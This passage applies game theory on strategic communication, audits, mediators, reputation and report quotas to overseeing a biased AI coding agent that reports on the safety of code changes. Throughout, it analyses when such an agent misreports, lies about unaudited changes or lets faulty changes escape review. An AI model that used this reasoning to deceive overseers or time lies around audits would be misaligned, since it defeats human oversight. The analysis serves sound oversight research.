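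A long horizon does not make that loss negligible when the two parties are equally patient. In the truthful phase, the overseer's action is always b below what the agent wants, so a longer truthful phase gives the agent more reason to imitate a slightly safer state. The scheme must then distort the early actions in proportion. Golosov and colleagues conjecture that the scheme would do much better if the overseer were more patient than the agent. If the overseer cares only about the final decision, the scheme works for every prior and any bias below 1/16, and the final decision is perfect.

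### Could an overseer use such a scheme?

The full scheme looks unpromising for overseeing a coding agent. Even the modest bias of 0.04 in the running example is more than twice what the theorem allows. The agent and the overseer must also share an intricate code, in which the meaning of an early recommendation depends on how every state is paired with another. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists but gives no reason to expect that they would find it.

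A more basic difficulty is that the overseer must act on advice it knows is slanted because it expects to hear the truth later. This is safe in the model, since the agent prefers to tell the truth once only two states remain and they are far apart. In practice, the overseer may be wrong about b or about the pairing. An agent that plans to reveal everything and one that plans to reveal nothing could then make the same opening request, such as a light check on the first batch. A company that approved such requests as policy could be exploited by agents that never go on to tell the truth.

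The threat is also weaker than it looks. If the overseer refuses the advice, the agent is supposed to babble until the end, even though both would do better on average if it went on to reveal which of the two remaining states is the true one. Once the overseer has refused, then, both have an interest in ignoring the threat. Nor does the threat work against an overseer who can run the tests independently or give the job to another agent.

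The case where only the final decision matters is more promising, because a company can sometimes create it. It could apply a migration to a copy of the database several times before the real run, where mistakes do little harm. But the early actions must still matter to the agent, because they lead it to name the right group. An agent that knows the rehearsals are harmless and cares only about the real run is in the same position as one that gives a single report.

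### Talking longer before a single decision

Now suppose the company applies the migration only once, but the agent and the overseer can exchange several messages beforehand. If only the agent talks, the extra messages add nothing. Ivanov (2015) notes in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* that an agent that already knows the state sends whichever sequence of messages leads to the action it likes best, so the sequence works like one long report. Asking the agent "are you sure?" three times therefore has no effect in this model.

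A two-way exchange involving chance, of the kind Krishna and Morgan proposed in 2004, does help. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) sets out the construction. For b = 0.04, the agent first says whether s is above or below 0.32, and at the same moment the two parties hold a lottery. If s is below 0.32, the agent then says whether it is also below 0.08. If s is above 0.32, the agent gives more detail only if the lottery allows it, which happens 79 percent of the time.

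| State | Action if the lottery allows more detail (79%) | Action if it does not (21%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 0.58 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

An agent at s = 0.32 would like an action of 0.36. Without the lottery, it would prefer 0.45 to 0.20 and so claim to be above the cut. With the lottery, that claim carries a 21 percent risk of an action of 0.66. Because losses are squared, this risk is just large enough to make the agent indifferent between claiming to be above the cut and below it. The uncertainty deters exaggeration, so the parties can place the cuts where they help the overseer more.

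Neither party can be allowed to run the lottery alone. After hearing "above 0.32", the overseer would always want more detail and announce that the lottery permits it. Instead, both parties announce a random number from 0 to 99 at the same time, add the two, and keep the last two digits. A result below 21 ends the conversation. If either party picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does.

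All this brings the overseer's loss down to 0.0128, compared with 0.0132 for a single report. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no exchange of messages of any fixed length can do better. They derive a lower limit on the overseer's loss for every way of communicating that leaves the final decision to the overseer, including through a neutral third party. For biases up to 1/2 the limit is

b(1 − b)/3,

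which for b = 0.04 is 0.04 × 0.96/3 = 0.0128. So for an agent with a small, known bias that already knows everything, conversation can save at most about 3 percent.

Conversation helps more when the bias is large. Krishna and Morgan also found an equilibrium that groups distant states together, much like the piano teacher's reports, and conveys some information for biases up to about 0.35. Goltsman and colleagues show that conversations of limited length reach the lower limit only when b is at most 1/8 or above 1/2, and above 1/2 no form of communication helps. For values between these, a third party does strictly better. They suspect the same holds for conversations with no fixed end, but have not proved it.

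In 2003, Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart characterised everything that two parties can achieve by talking as long as they like before they act, when one of them is better informed. Their theorem covers games with a finite number of states, so it does not apply to a state that can take any value between 0 and 1, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) point out in *Noisy talk*.

### Noise and mediators

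A mediator can help by adding noise to the agent's report. Merely passing the report on or shortening it would add nothing, because the agent could have shortened it without help. Roger Myerson gave an early example in which a message travels by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never released, and this doubt makes communication possible where a reliable message would have failed.

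Blume and colleagues add errors to the one-number model by giving the agent's message a small probability of being replaced with a random one. With the right probability, the overseer's loss reaches its lower limit. Goltsman and colleagues describe the same outcome using a mediator, who receives the agent's report of the exact state and makes a recommendation to the overseer. With b = 0.04, their formulas divide the possible states into four cells, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.20 and 0.52. The mediator usually recommends the midpoint of the cell containing the state, or 0.04 if the state is in the lowest cell. In about one case in 576, the mediator recommends 0.04 regardless of what the agent reported.

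Such a rare error matters because the alarming report is itself rare. Only 4 percent of migrations fall in the lowest cell, so false alarms make up about 4 percent of all alarms. These false alarms concern migrations that are much safer on average, so they raise the average state behind an alarm from 0.02 to 0.04, and the overseer's response rises too. The agent with the most dangerous migration wants exactly this response, whereas the ordinary four-cell equilibrium gave it only 0.005. Because the response is milder, agents are willing to raise an alarm for the worst 4 percent of migrations instead of only the worst 1 percent.

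Krishna and Morgan's conversation also gives the agent at s = 0 an action of exactly 0.04. This is expected, because Goltsman and colleagues prove that a way of communicating reaches the lower limit if and only if the agent with the lowest state is certain to get its ideal action.

A company could build such a mediator as a small program between the agent and the overseer. The program would have to hide the agent's original report from the overseer, and the agent would have to know this. Many companies have good reasons to keep complete logs, but the mediator would not work if the overseer could read the log before deciding. The gain would hardly justify giving up the log at a bias of 0.04, but at a bias of 0.256 the best mediator would reduce the loss from 0.083 to 0.063.

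### Controlling what the agent learns

So far the agent has known s from the start. In practice, an AI agent finds out how safe a change is by running tests and reading files, and the overseer often decides which tests and files are available. Controlling this access is a far more powerful tool than conversation.

Even a single test can greatly reduce the overseer's loss if it is deliberately coarse. Ivanov credits Paul Fischer and Phillip Stocken (2001) with showing that an overseer can gain by limiting what the agent knows. Suppose the agent learns from a test only which of 12 equal cells contains s. Its best guess is the midpoint of the cell, and with b = 0.04 it would like an action 0.04 above that. The action for the next cell up is 0.083 above the midpoint, slightly further from what the agent wants, so the agent reports its cell honestly. The overseer's loss is about 0.0006, compared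 with 0.0132 when the agent knows s exactly. The agent would gain by claiming the next cell if it knew that s was just below the boundary, but it can't tell where s lies within the cell.

Ivanov's own design uses a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which shows the agent whether s is above some level. The overseer sets the levels in advance, starting high and lowering them with each test. The agent reports after each test, and the overseer acts as soon as the agent reports "above". For the migration, the first test might simulate an extreme load that only the safest migrations survive, and each later test would simulate a slightly lighter load.

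If the migration passes a test, the agent benefits from saying so at once, because waiting can only lead to a lower action. If it fails, the agent knows only that s is below the current level. It could falsely claim a pass, but it prefers to find out more, because s may be far lower and the resulting action would then be much too high even for a biased agent.

The incentive weakens as the levels fall, because less remains to be discovered. With b = 0.04 and many closely spaced tests, the agent stays honest down to a level of 0.16. An agent whose migration has just failed at that level expects s to be about 0.08 and would like an action of 0.12. Falsely reporting a pass leads to an action of 0.16 and reporting the failure leads to 0.08. Both are equally far from 0.12, so the agent is indifferent, and at any lower level it would be tempted to lie. The overseer therefore learns almost the exact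 state of the safest 84 percent of migrations and treats the rest as one group, for a loss of about 0.0003. Unlike a single report, falling tests give the most detail about the safe migrations. An overseer who mainly needs to tell bad migrations from terrible ones may prefer the single report, or a different design, even though the average loss is higher.

Ivanov illustrates the idea with defence procurement, where the military wants to spend more on a weapon than Congress does. Congress could require field tests at progressively lower temperatures, with a report after each, to find the highest temperature at which the weapon works. Under this design, an agent remains honest if it already knows privately whether s is above or below some level, but not if it already knows s itself. This is a problem if the agent wrote the migration and understands its weaknesses, so the overseer might do better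 to give the tests to a separate agent that has not seen the code.

In an earlier paper from 2013, Ivanov showed that an overseer can learn the state perfectly in two rounds if the second test may depend on the first report. From the first test, the agent learns only which group of widely separated states contains the true one. The second test reveals the exact state only if the first report was honest. Golosov and colleagues compare this with their own scheme, which uses the same groups but requires the overseer to take bad actions along the way. In Ivanov's scheme, however, informative communication can collapse if the agent has even a little private information at the start, such as whether s is above or below some level.

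*Strategic Learning And Information Transmission* (Frug, 2014) gives the overseer much less control. The agent chooses which tests to run, and the overseer never sees those choices. The overseer knows only which tests exist and that each takes one unit of time. The agent may report once, whenever it likes.

In his example, a doctor's patient is equally likely to be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill. The patient should spend 0, 1 or 2 on treatment, respectively, but the doctor wants an ill patient to spend 1 more than that. A doctor who knows the diagnosis can credibly reveal only whether the patient is ill, because she would always describe a mild illness as severe. Suppose instead that she has to run one test for each illness, one after the other, and the patient believes a report of severe illness only if it comes after the first test. If she tests for severe illness first, she can report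 it in time, and she has no reason to lie about the second test. If she tests for mild illness first, she can pass it off as severe. But she would discover a severe illness too late to be believed, and the patient would spend only 1 when she wants 3. Her squared losses over the three states add up to 2 in the first order and 4 in the second, so she tests for severe illness first and the patient learns the true diagnosis.

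The result extends to any number of states, as long as one of them means that nothing is wrong and calls for a different kind of response. With ten other states and a bias of 1, an agent that knows everything from the start could at best tell the overseer which of three groups the state is in: 1, 2 to 4, or 5 to 10. If the agent learns gradually, the overseer learns the exact state. Without a state in which nothing is wrong, the agent stops reporting honestly near the bottom of the scale, as in Ivanov's design, and the overseer learns the exact state only when it is above some threshold.

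The timing of a report is informative here only because the agent could not have learned more by then. A software agent that can run a whole test suite in parallel before its first deadline has no such limit. The overseer would have to impose one, for instance by letting the agent start only one test at a time and recording when each report arrives.

In Pei (2015), *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, the agent chooses, unobserved, how finely to investigate, and finer investigations use up more resources. As long as it doesn't make that choice at random, the agent reports everything it has found, for almost any preferences, because it wouldn't have spent resources learning something it meant to withhold. But Frug notes that every equilibrium in Pei's setting conveys less than the best single report from an agent that already knew everything. An agent whose tests use up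 time or computing budget could therefore disclose every result it has and still leave the overseer poorly informed, because it never ran the tests whose results it would have wanted to hide.

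## Can checking reports afterwards make full detail credible?

A coding agent usually reports on a stream of different changes, and the company later finds out how safe some of them were. In the one-number model, each round has a new s, drawn independently, and the overseer learns its true value after acting. The bias b stays the same and the overseer knows it, so there is no doubt about the agent's aims. Checking gives the agent something to lose, because an overseer that catches it lying can stop listening.

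### What a lie gains and what it costs

Suppose the agent reports s exactly, and the overseer sets its action a equal to each report until it catches a lie, then ignores the agent permanently. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The overseer has no reason to deviate before a lie, because a = s is exactly what it wants. Ignoring the agent afterwards is also consistent, because babbling is always an equilibrium.

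An honest agent loses b² in every round, because the action is always b below its ideal. Its best lie is to report s + b, which produces its ideal action and eliminates this loss. A smaller lie would carry the same penalty for less gain. Near the top of the scale the agent gains less, because it can't report a number above the maximum.

Once the overseer ignores it, the agent loses b² + 1/12 per round on average, so each later round costs it an extra 1/12. The discount factor δ is the weight the agent puts on the next round relative to the present one, and all future rounds together weigh δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays when

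b² ≤ δ/(12(1 − δ)), or equivalently δ ≥ 12b²/(1 + 12b²).

For b = 0.04, δ must be at least 0.019, so an agent that cares about the next change only a fiftieth as much as about the present one would report honestly and in full detail. For b = 0.25, where a single report conveys nothing, δ must be at least 0.43. The requirement is this low because a lie slightly improves one action for the agent, while an agent that is ignored loses 1/12 in every later round.

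These figures are calculated from the model, and nobody has measured them in real agents. They also depend on δ, which reflects both the agent's impatience and the chance that the relationship continues. An agent on its last assignment therefore has a δ of zero and no future payoff to lose. Whether a language model has anything like a discount factor is an empirical question.

A milder threat can also be enough. With b = 0.04, the overseer could respond to a lie by returning to the ordinary four-cell reports, which leave each party 0.0132 worse off per round than full detail. By the same calculation, this threat requires a δ of about 0.11. With b = 0.25, the overseer has no such fallback.

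### Checking only some of the reports

Now let the overseer check each report with probability q, the audit rate. The agent still gains b² from a lie, but it suffers the penalty only if an audit follows, so the condition becomes

b² ≤ qδ/(12(1 − δ)).

Distrust may also be temporary. If it lasts ten rounds, the future weight falls from δ/(1 − δ) to δ + δ² + … + δ¹⁰. With δ = 0.95, it falls from 19 to about 7.6.

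| Bias | Smallest δ if the overseer checks everything | Audit rate at δ = 0.95, permanent distrust | Audit rate at δ = 0.95, ten rounds of distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.019 | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 4% | 10% |

Auditing one report in ten, or even one in twenty-five, would be enough for a strongly biased agent, as long as the agent can't predict which reports will be audited. If the company audits only changes to its payment code, an agent that knows this can lie freely about everything else.

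Delays in checking also make honesty harder to sustain. Suppose the overseer checks everything but learns the truth only D rounds later. An agent that has lied once knows it will be distrusted after the delay, so it may as well lie in every round until then. Adding up those gains gives the original condition with δ replaced by δ to the power D, which is the weight the agent puts on the round when distrust begins. With δ = 0.95, honesty can be sustained with a delay of up to about 16 rounds when b = 0.25, and about 77 when b = 0.04. If faults surface only after a year, that may be too late to keep an agent that submits changes every hour honest, unless it cares a great deal about what happens a year from now.

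All of this assumes that the check reveals s exactly. A real audit gives an estimate, so the overseer has to forgive small discrepancies. If it forgives reports up to 0.02 too high, a biased agent will report s + 0.02 every time. The overseer can subtract 0.02 from the report, as it would for an agent with a lying cost.

### Coarser reports can be harder to enforce

In this model, an agent often finds it harder to stay honest about four broad categories than about an exact number. Suppose there are four equal cells, b = 0.04, and a change falls just below the boundary at 0.25. The agent's ideal action is 0.29. An honest report leads to an action of 0.125, while reporting the next cell up leads to 0.375, so lying reduces the agent's loss from 0.0272 to 0.0072, a gain of 0.02. In general, an agent just below a boundary between two cells of width w gains 2bw by reporting the higher cell, as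 long as w is at least b.

That is more than twelve times the 0.0016 it could gain by lying about an exact number. The agent also has slightly less to lose, because honest reporting with four cells is worth a little less to it than full detail. The required δ is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the per-round penalty.

| Honest reports, b = 0.04 | Largest gain from one lie | δ required |
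|---|---|---|
| 2 equal cells | 0.040 | 0.39 |
| 4 equal cells | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 10 equal cells | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Exact number | 0.0016 | 0.019 |

When reports are coarse, the overseer has to treat very different changes alike, and its response jumps at the boundary between categories. Wider categories make the jump larger, so an agent whose change is near a boundary can gain more by claiming the better category.

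The four unequal cells from the one-shot model need no enforcement, even if the agent has no future interactions. So where the boundaries are placed matters more than how many there are. An overseer that can't check reports should accept the unequal cells and their loss of 0.0132. If it can check them, four equal cells would reduce the loss to 0.0052, but the same checks would support exact numbers more easily.

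Coarse categories do have one advantage when enforcement is weak. With four equal cells, the agent wants to lie only when its change is within 0.04 below a boundary, which is 12 percent of changes, whereas it is tempted every time if it reports exact numbers.

### Would the overseer carry out the threat?

The repeated game has a vast number of equilibria besides the honest one. Folk theorems show that when the parties are patient enough, almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each party does better than the worst outcome the other could force on it. The overseer can always ignore the reports, so it never has to accept a loss above 0.0833. Its loss in equilibrium can therefore be anywhere between zero and 0.0833, including so close to 0.0833 that the reports are barely worth reading.

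For repeated advice, economists cite Meng's *On the value of repetition for communication games* (2021), which characterises the possible payoffs as the discount factor approaches one. It fits checked reports imperfectly because the overseer in Meng's model acts on the history of reports and on public random signals. In Meng's job-market paper on the same problem, the overseer also commits in advance to a full plan of responses. Kivinen and Kuzmics point out in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2026) that the standard folk theorem for repeated games is enough when the truth is revealed each round.

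Kivinen and Kuzmics doubt that the threat behind the honest equilibrium is credible. They compare it to a parent's warning to a child that one lie will end all trust. After a lie, the parent would much rather talk things over than ignore everything the child says for years. The overseer of a coding agent is in the same position. Ignoring the agent leaves both of them 1/12 worse off in every round, so both would gain from agreeing to start afresh. If the agent expects such an agreement, the threat doesn't deter it from lying.

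They rule out such threats with a condition that Farrell and Maskin proposed in 1989. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both parties like less than another situation in the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this condition because both parties prefer its honest phase to its distrust phase.

Their main theorem is that no renegotiation-proof equilibrium brings the overseer close to its best payoff, however patient the parties are. For an overseer that wants a loss of exactly zero, the argument runs as follows:

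1. After a lie, the agent must do worse than usual, or nothing deters it.
2. The overseer must not do worse than usual, or both would agree to forgive the lie. Its loss must therefore be zero during the punishment too.
3. A loss of zero means that the agent reveals s exactly and the overseer chooses a = s.
4. But then the agent can lie during the punishment and get its ideal action, so the punishment is no punishment.

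By continuity, the same problem arises when the overseer's loss is close to zero, which leaves a gap at any level of patience.

The theorem requires some conflict of interest, and the overseer must have a single best action in each state that differs from its best action in any other state. Kivinen and Kuzmics show with an example that the second condition matters. If the overseer has two equally good actions in each state and the agent strongly dislikes one of them, the overseer can punish the agent without hurting itself, and full honesty with a loss of zero is renegotiation-proof. They also assume that the overseer has nobody else to ask, like a minister who cannot replace a permanent official. A company that can easily switch to an equally good agent can make a more credible threat than the theorem allows for.

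### Honest reports with a compromise action

What survives renegotiation is a bargain. In the quadratic version of the model, Kivinen and Kuzmics show that the best such equilibria for the two parties together have the agent report s exactly, while the overseer chooses

a = s + λb, with λ below 1/2.

The overseer knows the truth and deliberately gives the agent part of what it wants. The overseer loses λ²b² per round, and the agent loses (1 − λ)²b². The actions would be the same if the agent inflated its reports by λb and the overseer acted as if it believed them.

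The overseer can punish the agent by withdrawing this concession. The punishment that hurts the overseer least is to follow honest reports exactly up to a cap and treat every change above the cap as if it were at the cap. Without the cap, the agent could inflate its reports during the punishment.

For b = 0.04, this construction gives a smallest λ of about 0.36, so the overseer adds about 0.014 to each honest number. After a lie, the overseer stops adding anything and treats the safest 9 percent of changes as if they were at 0.915. This cap leaves the overseer about as badly off as the concession did, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. During the punishment, the agent does no better than in normal times even if it lies as well as it can, and another lie restarts the punishment.

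| Bias | Concession λb | Overseer's loss with the compromise | Best one-shot loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.0002 | 0.0132 |
| 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.0038 | 0.0833 |

Patient parties can approach these limits. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the overseer's smallest loss keeps rising with the bias but never exceeds about 0.0169, a fifth of the loss with no information. So the objection to grim trigger is correct in principle, but in this version of the model it makes little difference to the overseer's loss. An overseer with a slightly biased agent still gets nearly everything it could want from checking.

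The overseer might be tempted to use the honest report without making the concession. The agent can respond by merging the most dangerous changes under one label. For b = 0.04, merging roughly the riskiest 15 percent is enough to deter the overseer, and the agent loses no more by doing this than it does in normal times. This is a drawback for code review, because the overseer loses detail where mistakes do the most harm.

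The bargain looks worse when the overseer can only say yes or no. In another example from Kivinen and Kuzmics, the agent wants a yes every time. Applied to code, suppose that two thirds of changes ought to be blocked and the agent wants all of them merged. In the best renegotiation-proof equilibrium, the agent reports honestly, and the overseer merges every change reported as fit and a quarter of those reported as unfit. The overseer is then right five sixths of the time, compared with two thirds if it blocked everything. Few companies would accept that as a standing policy, and a regulator would be even less likely to. The bargain looks worse here partly because the agent's preference is more extreme, and partly because there is no middle option that would allow a small concession.

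A third example may suit an agent whose training rewards every merge equally. This agent wants the highest action it can get, whatever the state. The overseer's losses are squared as before, and the states are symmetric around an average. If the agent reports only once, its report is worthless. If it reports repeatedly, the overseer again adds a fixed concession to honest reports, and the concession grows as the states become more spread out. For the bell-like Laplace distribution, the overseer's smallest possible loss is about a quarter of its loss with no information.

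Kivinen and Kuzmics first prove their results under the strong assumption that, after each round, the parties see each other's whole strategy, including what the agent would have reported in states that did not occur. They then show that the main theorem and the results for the two models with a continuous state also hold if the parties see only the actual state, report and action. The yes-or-no results hold in an approximate form, in which renegotiating has a small cost. The impossibility result holds under even weaker monitoring. The compromise equilibria may not, because they require the overseer to know the true state after every round, and with an audit rate of 4 percent, the overseer learns it in only one round out of 25. The low audit rates above may therefore not be enough to achieve the compromise payoffs.

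Some experimental evidence supports the idea that an informed party needs something in return for honesty. In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, Wilson and Vespa (2020) had participants communicate in an ongoing relationship where honest revelation was an equilibrium. The outcomes were closer to babbling, even though participants in one-shot experiments usually reveal more than theory predicts. Wilson and Vespa attribute this to the parties' failure to coordinate on how to divide the gains from sharing information. Honest revelation did emerge when participants could coordinate on an "information rent", a payment to the informed party that plays much the same role as the concession λb.

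### Rules that a record can verify

A compromise also requires an overseer that deals with the agent repeatedly. Many people who read an agent's reports make only one decision, like a developer who installs a package once. They do whatever seems best given the report and the agent's record, and have no reason to make concessions. Best and Quigley (2017) study this case in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, where one long-lived sender faces a new receiver in each round.

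In the main example, a seller recommends items to a stream of customers. A third of the items are good, and a customer buys only if the chance that an item is good is at least one half. If the seller recommends only the good items, it makes a sale a third of the time. It would do better with a random rule that recommends every good item and half of the bad ones. If something bound the seller to this rule in advance, a recommended item would have exactly a 50 percent chance of being good, so customers would still buy, and the seller would make a sale two thirds of the time.

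Reputation alone can't achieve this, even if customers eventually learn the quality of every item. Suppose the seller has a bad item and the rule requires it to toss a coin to decide whether to recommend it. Only a recommendation can bring a sale, so the seller will follow the coin only if a later penalty cancels the gain from that sale. Future customers must therefore ignore the seller for a while each time it recommends a bad item, even when the rule permitted the recommendation. These penalties cancel the entire benefit of the random rule, leaving the seller no better off than with plain honesty and the customers worse off.

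An honest rule avoids these losses. Each state has one correct report, so a single comparison with the truth shows whether the seller broke the rule, and no penalty is needed as long as the seller follows it. Best and Quigley prove that, in all but exceptional cases, a patient sender can do as well as one bound in advance if and only if the record shows the truth without error and the best rule is a partition, with exactly one report for each state.

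A partition can be coarse. In *Honestly Dishonest*, an earlier version of their paper, Best and Quigley (2016) call a sender honest if it always sends the same message in a given state, even if several states share that message. "Rate every change to the login code as high risk" is a rule of this kind, and one case is enough to expose a breach. "Mention about half of the minor warnings" is not such a rule, and a single omission can't expose a breach because it might have been allowed. Coarse rules can still require a lot of patience. In one example, a mayor approves or rejects projects, a firm wants every project approved, and honest reporting requires a δ above 3/4.

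Random rules are sometimes worth having, and Best and Quigley propose a device they call a coin and cup to make them checkable. The sender privately looks at a coin before reporting, and everyone sees the coin afterwards. The rule can then specify one correct report for each combination of state and coin. The rule is still random to the receiver, but later readers can verify each report. In software, a cryptographically sealed random number that is opened later would do the same job. The mediator with its rare false alarms doesn't need this device, because a program does the randomising and the agent can't influence it.

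Errors in the record cause a different problem because they hurt honest senders. Suppose each customer leaves a review that is right with probability p. An honest seller will still get bad reviews for some good items, and customers must punish bad reviews if the reviews are to deter lying. In the example, the value of honest selling falls from 1/3 per round to (2p − 1)/(3p), a loss of about 11 percent when reviews are 90 percent accurate and a third when they are 75 percent accurate. Production incidents are similarly noisy evidence, since a safe change can coincide with an outage it did not cause.

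Judging many reports together reduces the damage, but only if readers don't see the full history. Best and Quigley describe an aggregator that shows each customer a single rating, good or bad. After a long run of reviews, it tests whether the share of bad ones is too high, and a seller that fails gets a bad rating for a fixed period. Customers must not know when the next test is due, because a seller with few bad reviews near the end of a run can lie without failing, and customers who knew this would stop believing the seller. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, concludes that coarse summary records can support any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, without that damage.

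Best and Quigley see a rough parallel in a 2002 rule from an American association of securities dealers that made brokerages disclose how their recommendations were distributed. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60 percent of the total to 51 percent almost immediately and to 42 percent by the next year, and prices responded more strongly to those that remained. This fits their model but doesn't test the effect of checking, because brokerages had to disclose how often they said "buy" but not how often they were right.

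## What can an overseer get when reports are never checked?

Suppose nobody audits the agent's changes and faults rarely cause visible incidents. The overseer receives many reports, each about a new change, and never learns which ones were true. The reports still provide some evidence if the overseer knows roughly how often changes are faulty. If about 30 in 100 changes usually have a fault, an agent that reports 98 in 100 as sound is almost certainly misreporting, even if nobody can tell which reports are false.

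### Rationing the reports

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, built a general method on this idea. They link many copies of the same decision and require each party to report each state, over the whole set, as often as that state occurs on average. The method then makes every decision as if the reports were true. They credit a 1982 paper by Robert Townsend with an early version, in which a person with an uncertain income shares risk with a partner and can claim a bad year only a limited number of times.

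Suppose each of the coding agent's changes is faulty with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The overseer rejects the changes the agent flags as faulty and merges the rest. The agent wants every change merged, so without a quota it would never flag any. The overseer requires it to flag exactly 30 of every 100 changes.

Suppose the agent flags honestly as far as the quota allows. If 35 changes are faulty, five of them go unflagged, and if 26 are faulty, the agent has to flag four sound ones. The number of faulty changes differs from the quota of 30 by about 3.6 on average, so about 3.6 reports in 100 are wrong. Half of those errors are faulty changes that pass as sound, so fewer than two faulty changes per 100 are merged instead of 30. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that the share of forced errors falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K for K decisions, so over 10,000 changes it would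 be about 0.4 percent.

But an agent that values every merge equally has no reason to flag the right 30 changes. Under the quota, 70 changes will merge whichever ones the agent flags, so it neither gains nor loses by lying. If it flagged 30 at random, 42 of its 100 reports would be wrong on average.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, give a simple test for when honesty is the agent's best reply. To keep the label frequencies right, the agent has to offset every faulty change it calls sound with a sound change it calls faulty. It therefore prefers honesty if merging a sound change is worth more to it than merging a faulty one. How much it wants merges in general and how often faults occur make no difference. With more than two labels, the test adds up the agent's payoffs across states, counting each state once. The total under honesty must be at least as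 high as under any reshuffling of the labels.

### Why a constant bias does no harm

The agent in the one-number model passes this test however large its bias. Let it report a number m for each change, and let the overseer set its action equal to m. The rule requires the reports to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the long run, as the true states are. The agent's average loss is then

average of (m − s − b)² = average of (m − s)² − 2b × average of (m − s) + b².

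Reports and states both average 1/2, so the middle term is zero. The last term doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The agent can therefore influence only the average of (m − s)², which is zero when it reports m = s. So among all reporting rules with the right overall frequencies, honesty is best for the agent itself.

For example, with b = 0.25, an agent whose two changes have safety 0.3 and 0.7 would like actions of 0.55 and 0.95. If it reports honestly, its loss is 0.0625 on each change, or 0.125 in total. If it swaps the reports, the riskier change gets 0.7, which is closer to what the agent wants, but the safer one gets 0.3, and the total loss rises to 0.445. The agent would like every change treated more leniently, but the quota fixes how often the overseer takes each action, so the agent can only decide which changes get which actions. It prefers the more lenient actions to go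 to the safer changes, which is what honest reports achieve. The same argument applies to coarser scales.

When the agent sees a whole batch of changes at once, the overseer can impose a quota by asking the agent to rank them. If there are K changes, the one ranked k-th from the bottom has an average safety of k/(K + 1), and the overseer sets its action equal to that average. With two changes, this is the comparison described earlier. The overseer's loss per change is 1/(6(K + 1)), whatever the bias.

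| Changes ranked together | Overseer's loss per change | Honest equal cells with about the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0556 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.0128 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00017 | 22 |

With 12 changes, a ranking already does slightly better than the best separate reports from an agent with b = 0.04, which leave the overseer with a loss of 0.0132 per change. The ranking also needs no enforcement, because each action is the overseer's best response to the rank. However, the overseer can't act on any change until the batch is complete.

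Detail accumulates slowly as the batch grows, as the last column shows. A ranking of 100 changes gives about as much detail as seven honest levels. Matching ten levels would take about 200 changes, and matching 100 levels would take about 20,000.

### An agent that wants the worst changes merged

The proof relies on the agent's ideal action rising with safety, which can hold even when the agent's bias varies a good deal. For example, an agent's ideal action might rise linearly from 0.5 for the most dangerous change to 1 for the safest. This agent is far more biased about dangerous changes than about safe ones, but it still reports honestly under a quota.

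The agent stops reporting honestly when it ranks changes in a different order from the overseer. If it most wants the riskiest tenth of changes merged, it rates them from 0.9 to 1 and makes room by rating every other change 0.1 too low. The reports are still spread evenly, but an overseer that takes them at face value loses 0.09 per change, more than the 0.0833 it would lose by ignoring them. In the example with 30 flags, an agent that prefers merging faulty changes flags 30 sound ones and lets every faulty one through, so about 60 reports in 100 are wrong. An overseer that suspected this couldn't fix it by reversing the labels, because an agent that expected the reversal would reverse them too.

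Ordinary training incentives can lead even an agent that is not a saboteur to want faulty changes to escape review. Suppose a flag leads to careful review instead of rejection, and training rewards the agent whenever a change finally merges. Review only delays a sound change, but it stops a faulty one. The agent therefore gains most from avoiding review on faulty changes, and it can use its flags on sound changes while losing little. For such an agent, a flag quota is worse than useless unless something else, such as random audits, penalizes the agent for faulty merges.

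Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem has limited application to oversight because it assumes private values, meaning that each party's payoff from a decision depends only on its own information. Under that assumption, an agent that swaps two reports doesn't hurt anyone else on average, so if a swap helped the agent, the target rule could not have been efficient. In code review, however, the overseer's payoff depends on the agent's information, so a swap can help the agent by hurting the overseer.

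### Who enforces the quota?

When changes arrive one at a time, the agent may run out of a label before the period ends, so the overseer needs a rule for that case. Renault and colleagues divide play into long blocks. The overseer follows the reports until the agent has used up a label, then replaces the agent's later reports with made-up ones that fill the remaining quotas. They prove that when blocks are long and the agent is patient enough, the agent's best reply is to report truthfully in most rounds.

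Under the quota, the agent may be worse off than if the overseer ignored its reports. Suppose the overseer would merge every change unread when 70 percent are sound. The agent would then get 100 merges in 100 if its reports were ignored, but only 70 under the quota. The agent can't avoid the quota by sending uninformative reports, because the overseer would still impose the same frequencies. The overseer keeps to the rule because the agent sees each action and would stop giving information after a breach.

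Renault and colleagues also find that more complex statistics, such as how often one report follows another, achieve nothing more if the states are independent from round to round. Patient parties can reach roughly those outcomes where honesty passes the swap test and the overseer does at least as well as with no information, provided some outcome meets both conditions strictly. Checking patterns over time can help when successive states depend on each other. In one of their examples, five states lie in a circle and the state always moves to one of its two neighbours. The agent would gain by swapping two of the labels in its reports, and the overall frequencies would not reveal the swap. But the swapped reports sometimes show a jump that the true state could never make, and if the gain is modest, the risk of such a jump keeps the agent honest.

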